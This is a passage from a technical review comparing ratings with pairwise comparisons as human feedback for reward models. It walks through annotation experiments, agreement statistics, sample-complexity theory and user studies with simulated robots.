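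The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on each quality, for a total of 3,750 ratings. After two days' rest, they compared paintings from the same category side by side, choosing one or calling a tie. They covered 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category, which gave 45,900 comparisons. The researchers sorted each expert's ratings into a ranking and used the Elo method from chess to turn each expert's comparisons into another.

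They measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W. To calculate it, add up the ranks that each painting receives from all the experts. If the experts agree, some paintings have very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the totals are all similar. With m experts and n paintings, and S for the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average,

$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

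The denominator makes W equal 1 when every expert gives the same order, and W is 0 when all the totals are equal. Suppose three experts rank three paintings, two of them in the order A, B, C and the third in the order A, C, B. The totals are 3, 7 and 8, with an average of 6, so S is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. The largest possible S is 18, and W is 14/18, or about 0.78.

For the real paintings, W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. These values correspond to an average rank correlation between two experts of 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. Comparisons had the higher W in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The gap was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour, so comparing helped most where the criteria were vaguest.

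Part of this advantage comes from the amount of data. Each painting received one rating from an expert on a given quality, but it took part in about 24 of that expert's comparisons, which gives chance slips an opportunity to average out. Five grades for 50 paintings also leave many paintings tied. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a control that uses single choices instead of whole rankings. They converted each expert's ratings into a win, loss or tie for the same 612 pairs, and then measured how often the experts agreed on a pair. They used Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

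$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted ratings. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when comparing directly and on 29% when their ratings were converted. Comparisons therefore keep a modest advantage without the averaging. The control equalises the number of answers in the calculation, but the experts still had to make 612 comparisons and only 50 ratings.

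A second control varied the number of experts. One expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated 0.860 with the ranking from all five, while the figure for one expert's ratings was 0.791. With three experts, the figures were 0.947 and 0.910. Comparing looks better with one expert or three, but it took far longer. A typical expert spent between 21 and 28 seconds on a pair and between 12 and 46 on a painting, and there were twelve times as many pairs as paintings. In total, the experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours rating. On average, three experts' ratings took about 1.4 hours altogether, and one expert's comparisons took 7.2. The three experts' ratings came closer to their panel's final order in a fifth of the time. The two panels had different final orders, so this measures only stability, but it suggests that getting a stable ranking by adding raters would have taken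 less expert time.

The comparisons also benefited from coming second, because the experts had already studied every painting. Zhao and colleagues collected the ratings first so that the comparisons would not influence the scores, and they acknowledge that some familiarity may have remained. However, they gave the raters reference paintings for each grade, which should have made the ratings more consistent.

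### Why the paintings still needed ratings

The experts agreed more on the order of the paintings when they compared them than when they scored them, but comparisons can't show how good any painting is in absolute terms. The experts also never compared a landscape with a flower painting, so the three rankings had no common scale.

Zhao and colleagues used a few of the ratings to supply one. For each category and quality, they looked for two paintings at each of grades 2, 3 and 4 on which the experts' ratings differed least, and ended up with between three and six of these anchors. They then calculated Elo scores from the comparisons, and after each pass through the data they moved the anchors part of the way back towards the score for their grade. A final formula converts the Elo score q of a painting into a grade s between 1 and 5:

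$$s=1+4\,\sigma(aq+b)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and the researchers chose a and b to fit the anchors. The order therefore comes mostly from the comparisons, and the level comes from the ratings.

To check the result, they repeated the calculation with a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two methods' grades differed by an average of 0.16 with anchors and 0.28 without. Some of that improvement is automatic, since both methods were pulled towards the same anchors, and agreement between them doesn't show that the anchors' grades are right.

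Anchoring comparisons with a small number of ratings may be cheaper than using one format for everything. Comparisons alone don't set a zero point, but a few dozen ratings of items on which people agree can set one.

### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers

The study closest to the training of chatbots is the one by Bansal and colleagues. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, comparisons of the same answers, all written by a small language model called Alpaca-7B. They then checked whether the rating of each answer in a pair implied the same preference as the direct comparison. For 500 pairs that people had judged, the results were:

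| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats agree in the cells on the diagonal, which add up to 40.6%. They therefore disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. (The introduction to the paper gives 58% for people and 59.4% for the language model GPT-3.5, but the tables have these figures the other way round.)

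People preferred one answer when rating and the other when comparing in only 14.2% of pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. Ties are common on a seven-point scale, especially when people give most answers a 5 or higher, as they did here, and a comparison can break such a tie without contradicting it. Among the pairs where both formats produced a preference, the two agreed about two times in three.

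Even this disagreement should be judged against how often people disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured that by checking one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others. They gave half a point when only one side had called a tie, and agreement came to 62.7%. Applying the same half-point rule to the table gives 40.6 + 22.5, or 63.1%. The procedures weren't identical, but the figures suggest that switching format caused little more disagreement than switching annotator.

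Bansal and colleagues suggest instead that people attend to different things in each format. In their summary, annotators gave higher ratings to denser answers but favoured accuracy when comparing. In one of their worked examples, however, the annotators who compared preferred an answer for its density and found the other dull, while those who rated marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions. Both patterns may occur, but without a consistent direction this is weaker evidence than Hsee's dictionary experiment, where the average preference reversed. Bansal and colleagues also found that the two answers were closer in quality when the formats disagreed. Ordinary noise would produce the same result, because a small error can reverse a near-tie.

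### Side-by-side translations

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) separated seeing two items at once from giving only a choice between them, which usually go together. Professional translators judged machine translations from Chinese to English and from English to German in three formats. In the first, they saw one translation and marked every error with its type and severity, from which the researchers computed a score. In the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they said only which translation was better or much better, or that the two were about the same. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats.

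Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Simply choosing the better of two translations, which is what preference-based reinforcement learning normally asks people to do, hardly improved on judging one translation at a time. Most of the gain came from marking errors with both translations in view, and it was large only for German. Song and colleagues suggest that a simple choice makes people weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once, whereas marking errors breaks the decision into steps. The simple choice cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

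The researchers had deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality. This made it a hard test for comparing, which should help little when items are nearly equal, as the calculation from Thurstone's model showed. People who only had to choose the better translation called a tie on 16% to 19% of pairs, while the scores from marking errors in each translation separately tied on about 7%. Some of the preferences implied by those scores probably reflected only which errors a translator happened to notice.

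The side-by-side format had a much clearer effect on how people marked errors. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in only 27% of cases if they saw the translations separately, and in 68% if they saw them side by side. But consistency also rose, from 27% to 47%, between translations that nobody had seen together. Song and colleagues think that comparing sharpened the translators' standards in general. The rise could also be due to timing, because they collected the separate judgments in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, when the translators had more experience and had already worked on the same texts.

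### A result in the other direction

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports higher agreement among annotators who used a five-point scale than among those who simply chose between two answers. Three groups of five annotators judged the same pairs of language-model answers. Agreement averaged 0.67 in the choice group and 0.72 in the scale group. When annotators judged some pairs again a week later, they matched their earlier answers 73% of the time with choices and 76% with the scale. The scale took 53 seconds per example, compared with 45 for choices.

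The annotators seem to have used the scale to record how strongly they preferred one answer in a pair. If so, the result favours graded comparisons over forced choices and has little bearing on ratings of single items. Because each group had a different five people, the difference of 0.05 could also be due to who was in each group.

Du's third group comes closer to scoring. Its annotators saw both answers and set sliders for how much they supported and how much they opposed each one. They were the fastest group, at 38 seconds, and had the highest agreement, 0.79. That would fit the idea that scoring two items together removes the drift in a person's standard as effectively as comparing them does. But the agreement figure is hard to trust, because the formula Du gives adds up the differences between all pairs of annotators and divides by twice the number of pairs, which halves the disagreement.

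### Agreement and accuracy

Most of these experiments measured agreement (how often people give the same answer as each other, or as themselves at another time) rather than accuracy (how often the answer is right). Low agreement limits accuracy, because two people who give opposite answers can't both be right, but people can also agree on a wrong answer. For example, if annotators who see two chatbot answers side by side all pick the one with the more confident tone, they will agree perfectly, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward confidence.

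The five factual tasks on Mechanical Turk are the exception, because Shah and colleagues knew the areas, ages and distances. In those tasks, comparing was more accurate than scoring as well as more consistent. The nearest equivalent for the paintings is a check against expert opinion, in the form of three broad quality levels that experts had agreed on through discussion. Rankings from comparisons put three paintings from different levels in the experts' order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for rankings from ratings.

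The practical test for chatbot answers is which kind of data produces a better system, and only Bansal and colleagues ran it with both ratings and comparisons. They had too few human judgments for training, so they trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 answers to each new instruction, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Human judges compared the picked answers with those of a stronger model, DaVinci-003. Answers chosen at random won 33.9% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those picked by the model trained on ratings and 45.1% for those picked by the model trained on comparisons.

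When people judged the answers by rating them instead, the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. The reward model trained on ratings improved the win rate by 5 points, and the one trained on comparisons improved it by 4.3. Each format gave the better result when the judges used it too, although the difference was very small when they used ratings. A test that favours neither format would need a separate measure of success, such as the score in a game or whether a robot completes its task.

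## Statistical theory of how many comparisons are needed

The annotation experiments measured how noisy ratings and comparisons are. We can use those measurements to calculate how many of each a developer needs. We start with a single answer.

### What one answer is worth

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, while a rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits. A comparison carries less if one outcome was more likely beforehand. If the reward model already gives one segment a 90% chance of winning, the answer carries at most 0.47 bits on average. At 99%, it carries at most 0.08.

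These are upper limits, which ignore noise. To account for noise, we can ask how precisely each kind of answer measures the gap g between two items. Suppose a rating is the item's true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s_c. In a comparison, the person picks the first item if g plus noise with standard deviation s_o exceeds zero. Statisticians measure precision by Fisher information, which is roughly one divided by the variance of the best estimate the answers allow.

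Two ratings measure the gap with a variance of 2s_c², so their information is 1/(2s_c²). If φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ its cumulative version, the information in one comparison is

$$I(g)=\frac{\varphi(g/s_o)^2}{s_o^2\,\Phi(g/s_o)\,\big[1-\Phi(g/s_o)\big]}$$

At a tie, φ(0)² is 1/(2π) and Φ(0) is one half, so this comes to 2/(πs_o²). One comparison then beats two ratings when

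$$\frac{2}{\pi s_o^2}>\frac{1}{2s_c^2}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s_o<\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,s_c\approx 1.13\,s_c$$

If people compared by silently rating both items and reporting the larger number, s_o would be √2 (about 1.41) times s_c, and the comparison would carry only 64% as much information as the two ratings. To be at least as informative as two ratings, a comparison must therefore remove some of their noise. In the earlier model of a person whose standard drifts between ratings, this requires the drift to be at least three quarters as large as the noise in each impression. If the two are equal, one comparison carries as much information as about 1.27 pairs of ratings.

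The advantage disappears as the gap grows:

| True gap, in multiples of s_o | Chance of picking the better item | Information in one comparison, in units of 1/s_o² | One comparison beats two ratings if s_o is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 1.13 s_c |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 0.94 s_c |
| 2 | 98% | 0.13 | 0.51 s_c |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.015 | 0.17 s_c |

When one segment is far better, nearly everyone picks it, so another vote for it adds almost no information about how much better it is. Two ratings measure a large gap as precisely as a small one, if both segments fit on the scale. Either format makes the order obvious, but a reward model must also capture the size of the gap, because the agent will trade a gain in one place against a loss in another.

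As the psychology section showed, a single answer about a near-tie is close to a coin toss, whether people compare the items or score them. Combining answers is more reliable, but the number needed depends on how often each one is right. If people pick the better item 76% of the time, the majority of nine votes is right 96% of the time. If they pick it 55% of the time, it takes about 270 votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

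### Ordering a pool of items

Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, but if preferences are transitive, we can infer some answers from others instead of judging every pair. Fifty items have about 3 × 10^64 possible orders, so identifying the right one takes just over 214 bits. Each comparison gives at most one bit, so no method can guarantee a complete order with fewer than 215 error-free comparisons. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, never needs more than 237. The share of pairs needed falls as the pool grows. For a thousand items, the minimum is about 8,530 comparisons, less than 2% of the pairs.

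Errors increase the number of comparisons needed. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits of information, and the minimum for 50 items rises from 215 comparisons to 404. In practice, people's mistakes are concentrated on pairs that are nearly tied, where a developer may need hundreds of votes on a single pair or may have to leave the order undecided.

Rating each of 50 items once on a five-point scale gives every item a place, but many items will be tied. The ratings carry at most 116 bits, and a full ranking requires 214. Each rating can still be reused to compare its item with all 49 others.

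To see how much this reuse helps, we can spread n comparisons evenly over all pairs of m items of similar quality. The squared error per item is then about 0.79 s_o² m/n, compared with s_c² m/n for n ratings. Comparisons give the smaller error if s_o is below 1.13 s_c, the same limit as before, but one comparison now replaces only one rating, instead of the two it replaced for an isolated pair.

The theorem that Shah and colleagues prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, mentioned earlier, covers the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method in the least favourable case. Writing E for this error per item,

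$$E_{\text{ratings}}=s_c^2\,\frac{m}{n}\qquad\qquad a\,s_o^2\,\frac{m}{n}\;\le\;E_{\text{comparisons}}\;\le\;b\,s_o^2\,\frac{m}{n}$$

where a and b depend on the noise and the range of quality, but not on m or n. In both formats, twice as many items require twice as many answers for the same accuracy. Whether to rate or compare therefore depends on the noise. The proof assumes independent, normal noise of a known size and enough answers to cover every pair.

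The constants are too loose to decide between comparisons and ratings in practice. In the first version of the proof, Shah and colleagues give b as 5/κ², where κ is the chance that the best possible item beats the worst, multiplied by the chance that it loses. Since κ can't exceed one quarter, b is at least 80. The theorem can therefore guarantee that comparisons are the better choice only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in ratings. In the later paper's simulations, the actual multiplier was no more than about 9 for well-chosen sets of pairs.

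### Which pairs to compare

The choice of pairs has a large effect on accuracy. If the comparisons form a chain, with item 1 compared only with item 2, item 2 with item 3, and so on, then the gap between items 1 and 50 can only be estimated by adding up 49 smaller estimates, each with its own error. If every item has been compared with every other, the gap between any two can be estimated directly and also through any third item, and the errors partly cancel when these estimates are combined.

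For 50 items of similar quality and a fixed number of answers, the same information formula gives:

| Pairs compared | Number of different pairs | Total squared error, relative to comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Every item with every other | 1,225 | 1 |
| One reference item with each of the others | 49 | 2 |
| A chain | 49 | 17 |

The reference item and the chain use the same number of pairs, but the chain needs more than eight times as many answers for the same total error. Shah and colleagues prove that this gap widens as the pool grows, because total error increases in proportion to m²/n for all pairs and the reference item, but to at least m³/n for the chain. A design that compares items thoroughly within two groups but links the groups through only one pair does as badly as the chain, because every comparison across the groups relies on that pair. Answers from Mechanical Turk workers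 also gave the largest errors with the chain and the smallest with all pairs.

Comparing every pair of 50 items takes at least 1,225 answers. When only a few comparisons can be collected, Shah and colleagues recommend choosing pairs that form an expander, a network in which each item has few partners but short chains of comparisons connect all the items. With four partners per item, 50 items would require 100 different pairs. Asking people to pick the best of several items instead of two changes only the constants, not the rates of growth.

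If no comparison connects two groups, as with the landscapes and flower paintings, the data cannot show how one group ranks against the other. Chatbot data have the same structure on a much larger scale. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, so no comparison connects answers to different prompts.

### Learning one function for many behaviours

A reward model can connect these islands because it does not learn a separate score for every item. Suppose the reward for a drive is a weighted sum of its speed, smoothness and distance from other cars. Three weights then determine the reward of every possible drive, and comparing any two drives helps to estimate those weights. The number of comparisons needed depends on the number of weights, not the number of possible drives.

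Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove a general version of this in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* Their method keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for some behaviour, the method checks whether the functions on the list give it nearly the same reward. If they do, the agent gets that reward without anyone answering a question. If they don't, a person compares the behaviour with a fixed reference several times, and the method removes the functions that fit the result badly.

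Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most in proportion to

$$\frac{D^2}{\alpha^2 t^2}$$

Here t is the error in the reward that the learning algorithm can tolerate. D measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions as the number of times, at worst, a learner can be wrong before it has identified the right one. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, D is roughly the number of features. If each combination of a situation and an action has its own reward, D is roughly the number of combinations. D² is therefore about 100 for ten features and about 100 million for 10,000 combinations.

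The formula does not depend on the agent's total practice time. The agent can practise for as long as an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm requires, while people judge only the behaviours on which the remaining reward functions disagree. Wang and colleagues conclude that, in this sense, learning from preferences is not much harder than learning from rewards.

The remaining term, α, is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into a chance of being preferred. The slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is almost zero for large differences, where nearly everyone gives the same answer. If the rewards of two behaviours can differ by at most 1, then 1/α² is about 26. If they can differ by 10, it is nearly 500 million. A real system might need far fewer answers than this worst-case bound, but for long behaviours the bound offers no practical guarantee.

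Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) prove in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* that one comparison of two complete attempts per round is eventually enough to learn near-optimal behaviour, if the rewards and the environment vary smoothly. The guaranteed improvement can be slow, however. For one moderately rough class of functions covered by the proof (a decay parameter of 2), the bound on the average shortfall falls with the twelfth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many rounds. For very smooth functions, it takes about four times as many.

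### Why the theory needs people to make mistakes

Wang and colleagues assume that the curve linking rewards to choices is known and always has some slope. They also prove that if either condition fails, because the curve is unknown or because people always pick the option with the higher reward, then in some cases no amount of data identifies the best behaviour.

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one policy earns a reward of 1 in a tenth of its attempts and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first is ten times better on average, but a judge who never makes mistakes prefers it in only 10% of comparisons. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula instead, the first policy wins 73% of the time when it succeeds and nearly 50% when it fails, or about 52% overall. Errors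 are less likely when the gap in reward is larger, so how often they occur gives information about the size of the gap. Xu and colleagues also show that error-free comparisons can produce a cycle, in which each of three policies usually loses to the next.

These results show that comparisons can be sufficient, but not that they are better than ratings. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two in a simple setting, where a system chooses one action in each situation and learns from a fixed set of past answers. The paper allows ratings to be distorted, as long as better actions still get higher ratings on average. In its main example, the average rating is the square of the true reward, so 0.1 becomes 0.01 and 0.2 becomes 0.04. This distortion brings the ratings of poor actions closer together,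 and a learner can need 16 times as many ratings to halve its shortfall. If comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula without any distortion, four times as many comparisons are enough.

That advantage comes from assuming that only ratings are distorted. When Ji and colleagues applied the same distortion to both formats in a problem with two actions, the advantage disappeared. Ratings needed fewer answers unless their noise had a variance above 4, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. (For near-ties, the information formula above puts this limit at 1, which is still very noisy.) But this test puts comparisons at a disadvantage, because with rewards between 0 and 1, their version of the formula has people choose the best possible action over the worst only 73% of the time. On the circles task in the annotation experiments, people were right 94% of the time. Like the minimax bound, Ji and colleagues'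 result therefore supports the conclusion that comparisons are better if people make them with less noise or bias than ratings, and that the mathematics alone gives no reason to expect this.

### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers are collecting the wrong data because comparisons don't record how much better one response is than another. In their example, two language models answer three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error on a medical prompt, while model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, model A is better by 99.6 overall.

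One theorem states that no algorithm can always find the model a developer likes best if its only data are choices between answers to the same prompt. The proof uses two models, one better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt, and another about the second. Both agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they supply identical data. Any algorithm must return the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model. More data of the same kind would not help, because the two data sets would still be identical.

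The proof assumes that people choose without error. With Bradley–Terry noise, the medical correction could win more consistently than the spelling correction, which would show that it is more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum reply that almost everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the two corrections would look equally important. Most data sets also contain only one judgment per pair, so they give no direct estimate of how often people would agree.

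### Asking what an improvement is worth

As an alternative, Whitfill and Slocum asked people for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. No money changed hands. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Anthropic and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. The labelers estimated that naming an amount added 6% to 10% to the time per pair. At 10%, a fixed budget would buy about 9% fewer judgments, a small loss if the amounts are meaningful.

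The researchers then trained one language model on the choices and another on the amounts. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) for the choices, which adjusts a language model to fit comparisons without a separate reward model. They used a version of DPO for the amounts that minimises the squared difference between the model's implied reward gap and the stated payment. On pairs neither model had seen, the second method's squared error was 56% lower.

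This measure favours the second method, which was trained to minimise it. DPO learns only to predict which response wins. A model whose predictions were exactly twice the payments would rank every pair correctly and get all the relative sizes right, but its squared error would be the same as that of a model that predicted zero for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to match the usual spread of Bradley–Terry rewards, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. The lower error shows that the payments follow a pattern a model can learn, but not that the resulting chatbot is 56% better.

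Other measures show smaller differences:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer that people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

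The pattern fits the theory, since the model trained on amounts does better on important pairs and worse on matters of style. But both models score close to chance on the first measure. Changing one training setting also moved the second model's score on that measure from 34% to 65%, so differences of two or three points may mean little.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence. Labelers judged three prompts on which two models differed, giving both choices and amounts, and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, the method based on amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for the method based on choices. The overall preference is a fairer standard because neither method was trained on it. Still, labelers who had just priced three differences may have decided by adding up the prices.

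The theorem applies only to questions about a single prompt, so defenders of comparisons can accept it and still use comparisons. A developer could ask people to compare across prompts, for example whether they would rather have the corrected medical answer or the two better-written ones, and the answer would settle the trade-off. Whitfill and Slocum relied on this kind of question themselves when they asked which of two models a labeler preferred. In practice, though, people can weigh up three prompts but not thousands.

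Willingness to pay is also a graded comparison, so the experiments support asking people how strongly they prefer one answer to another. The experiments did not test ratings of single answers.

### When people don't notice the difference

Both the defence of comparisons and the standard formula assume that people disagree more when the gap in quality is smaller. Xing (2026) questions this in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, because people with limited time and effort may overlook a large difference that is hard to see. A pair can be hard to compare because the two answers are close in quality, or because the important difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error.

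Xing's model gives the chance of preferring A to B as

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\eta+\beta\Delta)}}$$

where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would find after careful thought, β is how much attention the difference receives, and η is any bias towards one option, for example because of its format or position. With β at 1 and η at 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Now take a pair with a true gap of 0.2 and full attention, and another with a gap of 2 and a β of 0.1. In both cases βΔ is 0.2, and people choose the better answer 55% of the time. The data are identical, although one gap is ten times the other.

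Low attention also raises the number of answers needed. The Fisher information in one answer is at most β²/4, so halving attention cuts this limit to a quarter. Xing derives a minimum number of answers for finding the better of two options. For a gap of 1 and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 4 with full attention and 325 when β is 0.1. An even split of votes may contain almost no information about quality, although it looked like the most informative outcome at the start of this section.

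Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority chooses the better option in every pair. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these votes ranks B above A, because no set of three scores can match all the percentages and B's large margin over C raises its score. More votes of the same kind would make the wrong ranking more certain.

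Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models would add up to zero, apart from chance. The inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the total variation, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The result weakened when Xing counted ties as half-wins (p = 0.06). The misfit was also small, at 0.0034 bits per vote before correcting for chance. It need not come from attention, because the votes combine many people and prompts, and mixing different tastes can produce the same inconsistencies.

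Response times may help distinguish a small gap from one that people missed. Xing used an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest gaps. Annotation software could easily record response times, but they may be less informative for chatbot answers. Anyone who looked carefully at the bars could see the gap, whereas an annotator who overlooks a subtle error in an answer may choose quickly and confidently.

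## User studies in which people teach an agent

Training a robot or a game agent on people's answers provides the neutral test that the annotation experiments lacked, but researchers often don't run it with real people. A review of work on preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024 found that researchers had tested fewer than half of their algorithms on people other than themselves (cited in Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*).

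### Contractors against an error-free program

Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers also trained agents with a simulated teacher, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. The difference in performance between these agents and the human-taught ones shows roughly how much human error hurts training.

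On the robot tasks, human answers were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient, so in the worst case 700 human comparisons were as useful as about 350 error-free ones. On most of the Atari games, human answers worked as well as the same number from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer of the program's answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: contractors made mistakes, contractors working on the same agent disagreed, and their uneven pace concentrated their answers in a few periods of training.

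Agents sometimes learned better from people than from the true reward. Contractors judging Ant, a four-legged robot, were instructed to look first for a robot standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. In the racing game Enduro, an agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat one trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm. In Qbert, however, the agent taught by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

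The results from people are less certain than those from the program, because each comes from a single training run and one of the researchers compared the clips for two of the robots. The researchers also compared the clips for the new behaviours that had no score, such as the backflip, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Nobody in these experiments gave ratings, and the researchers' test of scores against comparisons used the program's exact totals, so it doesn't measure how well people would have scored the clips.

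With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time per comparison grew in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in this range, because comparing clips improved the reward model much more per answer than comparing single frames.

### Half an hour of rating and half an hour of comparing

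White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had the same people teach by rating and by comparing. They recruited 20 participants with no experience of the simulated robots. Seven taught Cheetah to run, seven taught Swimmer to swim, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, with the two sessions in random order and a ten-minute break between them. The clips lasted one to two seconds. The ratings and comparisons were used to train separate agents, which continued to practise after the person had left.

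Participants gave an average of 14.03 ratings per minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Over half an hour, that comes to about 421 ratings or 261 comparisons. Participants therefore spent the same amount of time teaching each agent but gave different numbers of answers, which is the right test for a developer who pays by the hour.

On Cheetah, the two formats produced about equally good agents on average, and on Swimmer the ratings did better. One of the Cheetah agents trained on ratings finished with a reward below −10, while most of the others finished above 20. White and colleagues suspected that some participants had misunderstood the task, so they also plotted the average for the top three participants on each robot. In those plots, ratings did better than comparisons on both robots. Both formats could teach Hopper to do a backflip, a task that has no score, and the researchers thought the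 best flip learned from ratings looked more like what they had wanted.

The plots of the top three are weak evidence, because the researchers chose which three of the seven participants to include after seeing the results. If results are normally distributed, the best three of seven average 0.82 standard deviations above the mean. So if the researchers picked the top three separately for each format, the format with more variable results would look better even if both had the same mean. The averages over all seven are fairer, and they suggest that half an hour of rating taught these agents at least as well as half an hour of comparing. With seven people per robot, a moderate difference in either direction could be due to chance.

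Participants also filled in questionnaires after each format and at the end. They found comparing more demanding and difficult than rating, felt more insecure and discouraged while comparing, and thought they did better when rating. Yet they liked the two formats equally. One participant preferred comparing because it was more of a challenge.

### How a good-or-bad rating trains a reward model

White and colleagues trained their reward model to predict rating classes rather than to regress on scores. The model adds up its predicted rewards over a clip and rescales the total to a number R between 0 and 1, where 0 is the lowest total among the rated clips and 1 is the highest. Boundaries divide this range into one interval per rating class, and the model gives the highest probability to the class whose interval contains R. Training raises the probability of the class that the person chose,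 using a cross-entropy loss like the one for comparisons.

With two classes and a boundary at B, their formula simplifies to

$$P(\text{good})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(R-B)}}$$

where k reflects how consistent the person is. If k is 10, B is 0.5 and R is 0.7, the predicted chance of a "good" is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a fixed boundary in place of the second clip. Mathematically, a good-or-bad rating is a comparison with an imagined borderline clip that the person has to keep in mind.

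The method sets the boundary B from the person's own ratings. If someone rates 60 of 100 clips as bad, B lies between the 60th and 61st clips, ranked from lowest to highest predicted reward. Someone who is consistently strict therefore causes no problem. But if their standard drifts, becoming stricter as the agent improves, the same boundary has to fit both their early and late ratings, a problem that comparisons avoid.

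Kharyal and colleagues found a better way to use ratings. White and colleagues' loss pulls all the clips in a class towards the middle of that class's interval, even if some are much better than others. Kharyal and colleagues' method instead draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and measures how far each clip's rank is from its class. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is the average squared difference, (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Only the order between classes matters, so the method in effect turns ratings back into comparisons.

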